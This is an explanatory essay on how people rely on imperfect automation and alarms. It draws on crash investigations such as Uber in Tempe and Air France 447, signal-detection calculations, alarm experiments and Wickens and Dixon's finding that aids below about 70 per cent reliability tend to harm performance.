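On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classed her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

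At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Its designers had added a one-second delay before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. The system warned the operator in the driver's seat 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking at her phone until about a second before the collision, and she braked after it. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving.

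The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to deal with their complacency about the automation. Distracted drivers kill pedestrians in ordinary cars too, but an ordinary car soon drifts out of its lane if the driver stops looking, while Uber's car stayed in its lane. The designers' mistakes then mattered more because the operator, who was supposed to correct them, was not watching.

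Five days later, a Tesla driver died at Mountain View, California, while using his car's driver assistance. Chajmowicz, van Elslande and colleagues (2024), in *Human Drivers and Automated Vehicles Team Up*, summarise the crash from the NTSB's report. The software mistook a worn road marking for the edge of the lane, steered towards a barrier, and accelerated because it no longer detected a car ahead. The driver had his hands off the wheel and did nothing in the seven seconds he had to react. Chajmowicz and colleagues describe this as a new kind of driver failure, caused by too much trust in the automation, and point out that thousands of people drove past the same spot every day. However, an earlier crash had already damaged the barrier, so the spot was dangerous for other cars too.

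A driver may respond at once and still have too little time. On 29 March 2025, three students died in Anhui province, China, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks. According to Xiaomi's timeline, the car was travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance when it warned of an obstacle ahead. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking, but the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, between two and four seconds after the warning. Unassisted drivers also crash at roadworks, but they do not have to take over the car in the same few seconds. The handover was abrupt, as it was on Air France 447, but the driver had only seconds to respond, compared with minutes for the pilots.

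### What case studies cannot show

These accidents are not a representative sample of what happens when automation goes wrong. Investigators study a fatal crash for months or years, but a crew that copes with a fault may not report it. In a public summary, the Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that every other crew with similar altimeter problems had dealt with them. Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008 and did not mention these problems in any of them. The airline's pilots also had two comparable incidents shortly before the crash and reported neither. At Air France, pilots reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise between May 2008 and March 2009. The airline found six more in its flight data after the accident.

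One crash and 15 incidents that ended safely are not enough to estimate reliably how often crews fail to recover. They imply a rate of about 6 per cent, but the data come from one airline, the rate depends on a single crash, and the incidents may have been easier to handle. The rate also leaves out flights on which the automation prevented an accident.

Before an accident, the same records can make a fault look harmless. In 2004 Boeing reviewed two incidents in which a false altimeter reading had cut the engines to idle, at 2,100 feet and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. Airbus, Air France and the regulators likewise thought the procedure for unreliable airspeed controlled the risk, although crews had repeatedly failed to apply it.

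Hindsight distorts the evidence in another way. Anyone who knows how an accident ended can pick out the one reading that would have prevented it and wonder how the crew missed it. Dekker distinguishes information that was physically present from information that people could realistically have noticed, given the display, their other tasks and what they knew. The Royal Majesty's receiver showed the letters SOL and DR for more than a day. They seem impossible to miss now, but the officers were reading coordinates from that screen while a detailed map showed the ship exactly where they expected it to be.

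Comparing people's actions with what others did in the same situation helps guard against hindsight bias. The BEA found that crews in earlier airspeed incidents had also tended to treat the stall warning as false. The Air France co-pilots' failure to react to the first brief warnings was fairly normal, so it cannot explain why their flight crashed and the others did not. The continued raising of the nose is a more likely explanation. Avoiding hindsight bias does not mean excusing every error. The Royal Majesty's second officer told the master that he had seen the buoy when he knew he had not.

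Findings about why an accident happened are less certain than findings about what happened, because they also depend on the purpose of the inquiry. Chajmowicz and his co-authors complain that road-accident studies often confuse the causes of a crash with who was responsible. Dekker and the Dutch Safety Board both studied the Turkish Airlines flight but gave different weight to the crew's errors. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) relayed a New York Times investigation reporting that Americans had pressed the Board to play down design errors.

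French courts have also disagreed about Air France 447. One acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but the Paris appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the appeals court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and that both said they would appeal. The BEA had listed the pilots' errors alongside failings in training, equipment and reporting. Its task was to prevent another accident, and it stated that its recommendations implied no blame or liability.

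It is even harder to establish what would have happened without the automation, because nobody can repeat the Royal Majesty's voyage without GPS. The loss of the Argo Merchant shows that a ship could run aground in those waters for other reasons, but not how likely that was. Researchers can make this comparison in an experiment by giving the same task to people with and without an automated aid and controlling when the aid fails.

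## How can an aid that adds information make people perform worse?

In some experiments, people perform worse with a diagnostic aid than without one. In principle, this shouldn't happen, because an aid that is right more often than chance gives its users some information, and they can ignore it if they find it unhelpful. Comparing these people with an ideal user, who makes the best possible use of the aid, helps show where the loss occurs.

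### What an ideal user would gain

Suppose an inspector sorts parts, half of which are faulty. She forms an impression of how likely each part is to be faulty, and the aid gives her a danger score of its own. An ideal inspector averages the two, weighting each in proportion to its sensitivity. If her errors and the aid's are independent, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, their combined sensitivity is:

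d'(together) = √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)²)

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) treats this as the best that a person and an aid can achieve together.

When events and non-events are equally common and the threshold is neutral, a d' converts into a percentage of correct judgements. That percentage is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point d'/2 standard deviations above the average. An inspector with a d' of 1.5 is right 77 per cent of the time, and an aid with a d' of 1.35 is right 75 per cent of the time. Together they have a d' of √(1.5² + 1.35²), or 2.02, and are right 84 per cent of the time. Even an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time (d' 0.51) would raise the inspector's accuracy from 77.3 to 78.6 per cent.

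Most alarms give less information than this, because they only alert or stay silent. When one alerts, the inspector cannot tell how far the danger score was above the threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed systems like this, in which an automatic monitor alerts a human one. The best an inspector can do with a yes-or-no alert is to move her own threshold, accepting weaker evidence of a fault after an alert and demanding stronger evidence after silence. With the 75 per cent aid, this would make her right about 82 per cent of the time instead of 84.

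Shared errors reduce the gain further. If a scratch on the camera lens misleads both the inspector and the aid, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If the errors in their scores had a correlation of 0.5, an ideal inspector who could see the aid's full score would be right about 80 per cent of the time, only 3 percentage points more than she would be alone.

Neither limitation makes an ideal user worse off, because she can ignore a useless aid. If an aid harms performance, the harm must come from how people use it. They may trust it too much, lose time checking its alerts, or neglect another task while they watch for its errors.

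### Giving an aid the wrong weight

The table shows how often the same inspector would be right if she used an aid in each of four ways, assuming her errors and the aid's are independent. Without it, she is right 77 per cent of the time.

| How she uses the aid | 60% reliable aid | 75% reliable aid | 93% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal use of a full score | 79% | 84% | 95% |
| Ideal use of a yes-or-no alert | 78% | 82% | 94% |
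| Equal weight to the aid's score and her own | 76% | 84% | 94% |
| Coin toss whenever they disagree | 69% | 76% | 85% |

Equal weighting loses almost no accuracy when the aid is about as good as the inspector, but when the aid is weak, she does worse than she would alone. With equal weights, the combined d' is (d'(person) + d'(aid)) / √2, so the aid does harm if its d' is less than about 41 per cent of hers. For this inspector, an aid does harm if it is less than 62 per cent reliable. An expert who is right 93 per cent of the time would need an aid that is at least 73 per cent reliable. The crossover point therefore depends on the user's skill and strategy as well as on the aid.

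Real users seem to perform closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether random patterns contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from a 93 per cent reliable aid. The patterns were hard to judge because each dot had only a 52 per cent chance of being the dominant colour. The researchers compared people's sensitivity with what seven strategies would produce, including ideal weighting and the coin toss. It came closest to the two least efficient.

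*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) describes a result similar to the one with coloured dots, for people judging whether two photographs show the same face. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found that people fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. In these studies people used the aid too little, which wastes much of a good aid's value but can still leave them better off than having no aid.

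People may underuse an aid because they move their threshold in the right direction after each alert or silence, but not far enough. Bartlett, Duncan-Reid and McCarley (2023) note that earlier research pointed to this "sluggish" adjustment. Sluggish adjustment cannot explain why an aid would do harm, because even a small move in the right direction helps. A person does worse with an aid than alone only if she gives up her own correct judgements too readily.

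Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, found both underuse of aids and harm from them. They had 80 students at Tel Aviv University sort products, half of them faulty, by the length of a bar on a screen. Each student worked alone first and then with one of two aids, each of which showed either "Sort out" or "Pass". Alone, the students averaged a d' of 1.79, equivalent to being right about 81 per cent of the time.

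The weaker aid was right 70 per cent of the time, and students who used it fell to a d' of about 1.6, or 79 per cent correct. Wiczorek and Meyer thought these students should have ignored it. An ideal user could have done better than ignoring it by giving its advice a little weight, and would have been right about 84 per cent of the time if its errors were independent of hers. All the students worked without an aid first, so tiredness may explain part of the fall, but students with the better aid worked in the same order and did not get worse.

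The better aid was right 90 per cent of the time. Students who used it without being told whether their decisions were correct reached a d' of 2.0, which was not reliably higher than the unaided score. They would have done much better by copying the aid every time.

Misplaced trust does not fully explain the harm. After training with the weaker aid, students rated their trust in it at 2.5 out of 5, well below their average confidence in their own judgement (3.5), but they still followed some of its advice. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate. They feel they should take some notice of it because somebody provided it to help, and that they should also contribute something themselves. This would explain why people use a poor aid too much and a good one too little.

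### The cost of checking

The students in these experiments had no other task. Alarms matter most to people who are busy with something else, and for them the time and attention spent on a fallible alarm can hurt performance more than its bad advice does.

Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving ball on target at the top of a screen, and also monitored a gauge below it that the researchers had deliberately made hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and the student had to work out whether the total was within a range that changed every 30 seconds. If it was outside the range, the system had failed and the student had to press a key. The researchers paid bonuses for performance and asked for equal effort on both tasks.

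After practice, each student completed 80 trials, half of which included a failure. One group had no aid. The other groups had a voice alert with one of three patterns of error:

- The perfect aid signalled all 40 failures and gave no false alarms.
- The false-alarm-prone aid also signalled all 40 failures, but gave false alarms on 32 of the 40 trials without one.
- The miss-prone aid signalled only 8 failures and missed 32, but gave no false alarms.

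Both imperfect aids were 60 per cent reliable, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect. A student with the false-alarm-prone aid could therefore have ignored the gauge until the alert sounded, because the aid was always right when it was silent. A student with the miss-prone aid could have pressed the key at every alert without checking.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Miss-prone aid | False-alarm-prone aid |
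|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection sensitivity (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 0.88 s | 1.91 s |
| Response time after a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |
| Agreement with true alerts | – | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 82% | 92% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | – | 35% |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | 5% | – |

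At a neutral threshold, the sensitivities mean that students would be right about 94 per cent of the time without an aid, 90 per cent with the miss-prone aid and 85 per cent with the false-alarm-prone one. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were clearly less accurate and slower than those with no aid. With only about eight students in each group, the difference between the miss-prone aid and no aid could be due to chance.

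Students whose aid tended to miss failures acted at once when it sounded. They watched the gauge closely when it was silent, and caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. Students whose aid tended to give false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

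This attention made people worse at the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues measured how far the ball strayed from the target before any alert or failure in each trial. The average error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their technical report gives 98 for no aid and 131 for the perfect aid but describes the perfect aid as an improvement, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, the groups with no aid or a perfect aid tracked the ball better than the groups with imperfect aids.

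*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) recorded where people looked. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched four system gauges for failures. One group had no alarm for the gauges, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that each made four errors over ten failures. The false-alarm-prone alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the miss-prone alarm missed three failures and gave one false alarm.

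When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure. Pilots without an alarm took 7.2 seconds on average to respond, while those with an imperfect alarm took 3.0 to 3.4 seconds. Even a poor alarm was useful in these conditions. The results reversed when a failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target:

| Failures while the pilot was busy | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Miss-prone alarm | False-alarm-prone alarm |
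|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 92% | 100% | 58% | 42% |
| Response time | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 14.8 s | 23.3 s |
| Time until the pilot first looked at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 4.0 s | 16 s |

Busy pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after it sounded, then spent about 7 seconds longer checking them than pilots with a perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm was prone to missing failures spent 19 per cent of their viewing time on the gauges even when they were not busy, compared with 13 per cent for pilots with no alarm. Knowing that the alarm might fail seems to have made them more watchful than pilots with no alarm, but they detected no more failures.

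These percentages come from only ten failures per pilot, divided between busy and quiet periods, so the exact figures are uncertain. The difference between busy and quiet periods is more informative. A pilot with time to spare can easily check an alert and benefit from it, but a busy pilot has to interrupt another task to check it or take the risk of ignoring it.

### Why false alarms affect reliance as well as compliance

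Misses should reduce reliance, because they make silence less trustworthy, and false alarms should reduce compliance, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In the gauge experiment, misses reduced only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more but still acted on the aid's alerts immediately. False alarms reduced compliance and also seemed to reduce reliance, since students tracked the ball badly even while the aid was silent and they had no reason to look at the gauge.

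Dixon and colleagues offered three possible reasons, one of which was that alerts interrupted the students. The false-alarm-prone aid gave alerts on 72 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one. But alerts came between 5 and 12 seconds into a 30-second trial, and the researchers measured tracking before the alert. For interruptions to explain the poor tracking, an alert in one trial would have had to disturb a student well into the next.

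They also suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A student who hears an alert and sees a normal gauge knows immediately that the aid was wrong, but may not discover a miss until the trial ends. After frequent, annoying errors, people could decide that the aid is bad and stop distinguishing between its alerts and its silence. Visibility is a plausible explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, mention evidence that false alarms can discourage people from using an aid more than misses do, even when both kinds of error look alike.

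The last suggestion was that students glanced at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert more quickly. If so, the strategy failed, because they were the slowest group to respond.

General distrust explains the effects of false alarms better than those of misses. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found that trust partly explained the link between false alarms and compliance, but found evidence that it did not explain the link between misses and reliance. People may watch the gauges themselves simply because they know the aid misses things. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, used a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision alarm and found that recent errors lowered trust more than earlier ones. People who had driven such vehicles were less likely than others to rely on the alarm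 when it sounded.

### Evidence that false alarms can be the lesser problem

The experiments with student pilots and approaching aircraft had a different result. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, which meant more false alarms but fewer misses, the pilots' own detection sensitivity rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their error on a joystick task fell from 274 to 245. False alarms slowed the pilots by about a second in some conditions, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. Wickens and Colcombe thought this delay might have improved accuracy, since a collision course becomes easier to recognise as the two aircraft get closer. They could not fully explain why the improvement was so large.

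False alarms may have done more harm in the gauge experiment partly because its aid had a more extreme threshold. If one allows half an error for each perfect score, as researchers commonly do, the imperfect aids in that experiment had a d' of about 1.4, almost the same as the pilots' alert. But the gauge aid gave a false alarm on 80 per cent of the trials without a failure, compared with 47 per cent for the pilots' alert at its lower threshold. The gauge aid sounded on nine trials out of ten, so each alarm gave its user very little information.

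The threshold cannot explain everything, because the drone pilots had trouble with an alarm that was right about three times out of four, roughly as often as the alert for approaching aircraft. The failures they were watching for did not become easier to judge with time, as a collision course does, so the pilots gained less by waiting. The two aircraft experiments also used separate groups of 12 pilots. They had no group without an alert, so they can show that one threshold worked better than another, but not whether either alert was better than none.

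Colcombe reached the opposite conclusion in a dissertation on the same kind of cockpit display. Across four experiments, higher false-alarm rates led to worse tracking and less accurate working memory. Studies of driving also disagree. The 2026 paper *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* describes an experiment in which people ignored both more and less reliable warnings. It also mentions an earlier study in which false alarms helped because drivers had learned to ignore the unreliable system and were less affected when it missed a hazard.

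The most consistent finding is that frequent false alarms make people slower or less willing to respond to alerts. Their effect on other tasks varies, probably because an alarm with a lower threshold interrupts people more often but also misses fewer events, so they don't need to check the raw data while the alarm is silent.

### Can better alarm design prevent the harm?

Choosing an alarm's threshold requires estimating how people will respond to its alerts. Suppose an alarm sounds for 95 out of 100 events, but its users have heard so many false alarms that they act on only 60 per cent of its alerts. If they notice no events without the alarm, they deal with 57. A less sensitive setting that signals only 70 events would do better if people acted on 90 per cent of its alerts, because they would deal with 63. Designers who looked only at the alarm's hit rate would choose the worse setting.

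Experiments have not found a single best threshold. Wickens and Colcombe favoured a low one, with about four false alarms for every miss, but warned against extending their result to rare events, where most alerts would be false. They cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. Both positions can be right if the best threshold depends on how rare the event is, how serious a miss would be and how busy the user is. A designer would then have to test the alarm with people who are also doing the rest of their job.

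Graded alarms are meant to ease this trade-off. They add one or more intermediate levels, such as an amber light for a possible conflict and a red one for a probable conflict, so that a busy person can respond quickly to serious alerts and leave the others until later. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) list several studies in which graded alarms helped, including one with four levels of urgency and another whose aid ranked possible target locations on a five-point scale.

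Other experiments found no benefit. Wickens and Colcombe gave pilots an intermediate warning for aircraft that would pass just inside or just outside the three-mile limit. The warning did not improve detection overall, and at the neutral threshold the pilots' tracking error rose from 265 to 282. Colcombe's dissertation reports that graded alerts did not make up for the harm from more false alarms. In the experiments with coloured dots, people did about equally well whether or not the aid showed the strength of its evidence. Bartlett and McCarley tried other ways of displaying the aid's judgement in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and the format did not change how much people depended on the aid.

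These mixed results are less surprising given the ideal-user calculation. With a 75 per cent aid, even a perfect user gains only about 2 percentage points from seeing the full score instead of a yes-or-no alert. Someone who already uses a simple alert poorly may gain nothing. Graded alarms probably help more when people need to decide what to look at first, but an intermediate level also gives them more to interpret, and in the aircraft experiments it sometimes slowed pilots who had a difficult control task.

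Changing the form of the alert can have a larger effect. At the neutral threshold, Wickens and Colcombe's pilots had a detection sensitivity of 2.14 with spoken alerts and 1.37 with visual ones, and tracked equally well with both. The visual alert was bright enough to notice without looking away from the joystick task, so Wickens and Colcombe attributed the difference to people's ability to take in sounds and images at once. The advantage of spoken alerts nearly disappeared at the lower threshold, where they also seemed to make tracking slightly worse. A voice is harder to ignore when it interrupts more often, so spoken alerts suit alarms that don't sound too often.

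People can correct an aid's errors when they have access to the raw data. In the gauge experiment, students could overrule 95 per cent of misses and 65 per cent of false alarms because they could see the gauge. Without such access, people tend to follow an aid about as often as they think it is right, which is a poor strategy. If 60 per cent of alerts are true, and acting on a false alert is as bad as ignoring a true one, someone who acts on every alert is right 60 per cent of the time, while someone who acts on a random 60 per cent of alerts is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

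Raw data helps only if people can check it quickly. Students had to do mental arithmetic to read the gauge, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid responded slowly and still made many errors. Marking the safe range on the dial would have made each check faster, and probably reduced the harm from false alarms. Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their gauge was badly designed by practical standards, but pointed out that many real gauges are too.

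The way an aid presents its advice can also affect how carefully people look. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searched breast scans with software that marked suspicious areas. Those who used the marks to confirm their judgement missed 21 per cent of cancers, compared with 32 per cent for those who used an interactive mode, and gave no more false alarms. The two groups were in separate experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test.

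Feedback helped the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study use the better aid. Those who were told after each decision whether they had been right reached a d' of 2.48, compared with 2.0 for those who were not, but this was still slightly below the aid's own 2.6. Feedback made no difference with the weaker aid, which continued to lower performance. Feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs, because someone has to find the right answer soon after each decision. A factory can measure a rejected part within minutes, but a radiologist may wait months or years to learn that a scan contained a cancer.

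## What did Wickens and Dixon find?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that people do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one when the aid is less than about 70 per cent reliable. A single experiment tests only one or two aids on one task, so in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007) they combined the results of many experiments, comparing how reliable each aid was with whether it helped or harmed the people using it.

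### Choosing the studies

Rein and colleagues, who later repeated the analysis with a different method, list four conditions that a study had to meet:

1. The user could see all the raw data available to the aid.
2. The study compared people who had no aid with people who had an aid that made errors.
3. The study described the aid's output in enough detail to calculate its reliability.
4. Users had experienced the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it made them.

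The first condition limits the synthesis to aids that supplement information users can still get for themselves. A driver with a collision warning can still see the car in front, so any change in her driving comes from the warning, not from a different view of the road. The second condition provides the comparison. Many of the studies also tested a perfect aid, but Wickens and Dixon left those results out.

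To meet the third condition, a study would ideally report the aid's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, but researchers disagreed about what counted as a case. Rein and colleagues found that some studies reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95 per cent of cases. Two aids listed in the synthesis as 70 per cent reliable could therefore differ greatly in how well they detected events.

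The fourth condition excludes people with badly mistaken expectations. Someone who believes an alarm is perfect may follow it even when it is obviously wrong, and her result would reflect that false belief as much as the alarm's reliability.

Wickens and Dixon count 20 studies in their abstract, while Rein and colleagues count 16 and don't explain the difference. Rein and colleagues' own figures are also slightly inconsistent. They kept nine of the 16 studies for their re-analysis but name eight that they dropped, which makes 17. Most likely, people count studies differently, since one article can contain several experiments and two reports can describe the same experiment.

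The discrepancy does not affect the 70 per cent figure, because Wickens and Dixon based it on 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance, not on the number of studies. A study that tested two aids, or measured both speed and accuracy, could supply several comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than 35 separate experiments would be. If the participants in one study were unusually good at ignoring false alarms, this would affect every comparison from that study. Wickens also co-authored at least four of the studies, so some of the comparisons came from similar tasks and methods.

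### Turning results into scores

The studies measured performance in different units, such as seconds, percentages and distance from a target. Wickens and Dixon put the results on one scale by giving each comparison a score based on statistical significance. A difference counted as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
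| 2 | People did significantly better than with another aid of different reliability, which was itself significantly better than no aid |
| 1 | People did significantly better than with no aid |
| 0 | No significant difference |
| −1 | People did significantly worse than with no aid |
| −2 | People did significantly worse than with another aid of different reliability, which was itself significantly worse than no aid |

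The experiment in which students monitored a hard-to-read gauge was part of the synthesis and shows how the scoring works. In the version that Dixon and colleagues reported in 2006, students with no aid had a detection sensitivity of 3.03, compared with 2.04 for those whose aid was prone to false alarms. Chance would produce such a large difference less than 1 per cent of the time, so this comparison scores −1. Students with the miss-prone aid had a sensitivity of 2.61, which was also lower than with no aid, but chance would produce a difference this size more than 10 per cent of the time, so the comparison scores 0. Both aids were 60 per cent reliable, so both scores go at 60 per cent on the graph.

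Students did significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one. This result does not lower its score to −2, because the two aids were equally reliable and the miss-prone aid was not significantly worse than no aid.

A score of −2 requires a study with at least two levels of reliability. Suppose people detect 90 per cent of faults on their own, 84 per cent with an aid that is 80 per cent reliable, and 75 per cent with an aid that is 60 per cent reliable. If both drops are significant, the better aid scores −1 and the worse one −2. If the researchers had tested only the worse aid, the same performance would have scored −1. The score therefore depends partly on what else the researchers tested, although Rein and colleagues note that the rule for scores of 2 and −2 affected only a few comparisons.

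A score of 0 is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the aid made no difference or that the study had too few participants to detect one. With about eight students in each group, as in the gauge experiment, an aid could do moderate harm and still score 0. In a study with several hundred participants, an aid that did almost no harm could score −1. The scores show the direction of an effect and whether the evidence for it is statistically convincing, but not its size.

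### The 70 per cent crossover

Wickens and Dixon then used linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of points, to predict the score from the aid's reliability. More reliable aids tended to have better scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below 0.70, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it, and above 0.70 the reverse was true.

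An aid that is 70 per cent reliable should, on average, make no difference. The line gives no reason to expect a sudden change there, so an aid that is 68 per cent reliable should do only slightly worse than one that is 72 per cent reliable. The confidence interval is too wide to show which side of the true crossover either aid is on.

The interval also describes only the average crossover across these studies, so the crossover for a particular user or task may lie outside it. The crossover was 62 per cent for the inspector in the earlier example, who gave equal weight to the aid's judgement and her own, and 73 per cent for an expert. A synthesis that combines novices and experts will produce a figure in between, which may be wrong for both.

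The crossover reflects how people behave, since an ideal user would never do worse with an aid than without one. Wickens and Colcombe wrote in the same year that people may keep depending on an aid when it has become so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it. They put this threshold at about 75 per cent, citing the synthesis and one other study. The difference between 70 and 75 per cent is well within the margin of error.

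Wickens and Colcombe also expressed the threshold as a sensitivity, a d' of 1.35. The same conversion gives a d' of 1.05 for 70 per cent reliability, and a range of 0.66 to 1.48 for the confidence interval. These figures assume that events and non-events are equally common and that the alarm's threshold is neutral. When events are rare, a useless alarm that never sounds can be more than 70 per cent reliable.

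*Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports that people fall further short of the best possible performance as aids improve. This is compatible with the upward slope, because people can gain more from a 95 per cent reliable aid than from an 80 per cent reliable one and still miss more of the benefit they could have had from it.

Researchers now use the 70 per cent figure as a rule of thumb for AI systems. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an experiment with an AI system that was exactly 70 per cent reliable. People looked for faulty products alone, with the AI's verdicts, or with its verdicts and explanations. The unexplained verdicts did not change their error rate, as the synthesis would predict. With explanations, people made fewer errors than in either of the other conditions, which surprised the researchers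 because the AI was so unreliable. The researchers compared the explanations to visual cues, which direct attention to part of an image, and warned that aids with clear benefits of this kind usually carry a high risk of overreliance.

This result is consistent with the synthesis, which averaged over aids that presented their advice in different ways. It suggests that a designer who cannot raise an aid's accuracy above about 70 per cent could still make it useful by changing what it shows.

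### Why reliability matters more to busy people

Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability had a stronger effect when people had a high workload. They interpreted this as a sign that busy people depend more on the aid to keep up their performance on other tasks.

A simple calculation shows why greater dependence would have this effect. Suppose a person checks some of an aid's judgements against the raw data and accepts the rest. When she checks, she is right 90 per cent of the time. When she accepts the aid's judgement, she is right as often as the aid is. If c is the share of judgements she checks and r is the aid's reliability, then:

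accuracy = c × 90% + (1 − c) × r

| | 60% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid | 98% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has time to check 80% of judgements | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| Has time to check 20% of judgements | 66% | 90% | 96% |

When she has time to check most of the judgements, replacing the best aid with the worst lowers her accuracy by 8 percentage points. The drop is 30 points when she is busy, because she no longer catches most of the aid's errors. A busy person therefore gains more from a good aid but also loses more from a poor one. Wickens and Colcombe cite the synthesis when they write that alarms have been most effective for people doing several tasks at once.

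Later research supports the first part of this interpretation, that people decide how much to check. Schuler combined results from experiments that had recorded whether people verified an aid's judgements. People acted on more alerts without checking them as the aid's positive predictive value rose, and accepted more silences without checking as its negative predictive value rose. In his own experiments, participants used an automated aid to look for threats in images while also doing a tracking task, similar to a pilot holding an aircraft steady. They adjusted their behaviour using feedback after each trial, and accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so they could give more attention to tracking.

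The evidence on whether people actually protect their other tasks is more mixed. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the ground less. Wickens and Colcombe say earlier results are ambiguous about how an alarm's threshold affects other tasks.

Most of the 35 comparisons measured only the task that the aid helped with, so the 70 per cent figure largely leaves out how well people did their other tasks. A nurse might let a fallible monitor watch one patient so that she can treat another. If she responds slightly later to the first patient's problems, the monitor may score −1, even though she used the time it saved to treat the second patient well. If she keeps leaving the second patient to investigate false alarms, the monitor may score 1 on the first patient's care while the second patient suffers. The crossover for the whole job could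 therefore be lower or higher than for the aided task.

### What the synthesis could not measure

Wickens and Dixon studied people who knew that their aid made errors, so their results reveal little about how people respond when an aid that has always worked fails for the first time. Studying that requires an experiment like the one in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), in which people used a decision aid that worked correctly many times before it first failed. The aid gave wrong advice in some failures and no advice in others. Each participant in such an experiment can experience only one first failure, whereas each student who had an imperfect aid in the gauge experiment encountered 32 errors after practice.

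The GPS on the Royal Majesty had been dependable for years, so the ship's officers faced something close to a first failure. Their behaviour would have been hard to predict from a study of officers who had been told that the receiver would be wrong on three voyages in ten and had practised spotting its errors.

The synthesis also provides little information about aids whose users cannot see the raw data. Nobody can see or smell carbon monoxide, so a family without a detector has almost no chance of noticing a leak before they fall ill. Even a detector that missed 40 per cent of leaks would warn them of far more than they could notice by themselves. The 70 per cent figure comes from tasks that people could already do to some extent, where an aid could do harm by leading them to abandon correct judgements. The family has few correct judgements to abandon, although constant false alarms could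 still lead them to unplug the detector.

The synthesis also excludes automation that controls a process. An autopilot that works 70 per cent of the time would be intolerable, since the crew would have to rescue the aircraft on three flights in ten. For the same reason, a self-driving system is not necessarily safe just because it is more than 70 per cent reliable.

Short experiments also do not measure the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. At the start of an experiment, the people with an aid and those without one have roughly the same ability. But after ten years with an aid, a person may be worse at the task than a colleague who has always done it unaided. Testing her with and without the aid on a single day would then overstate the aid's benefit, because her unaided performance would already reflect her loss of skill.

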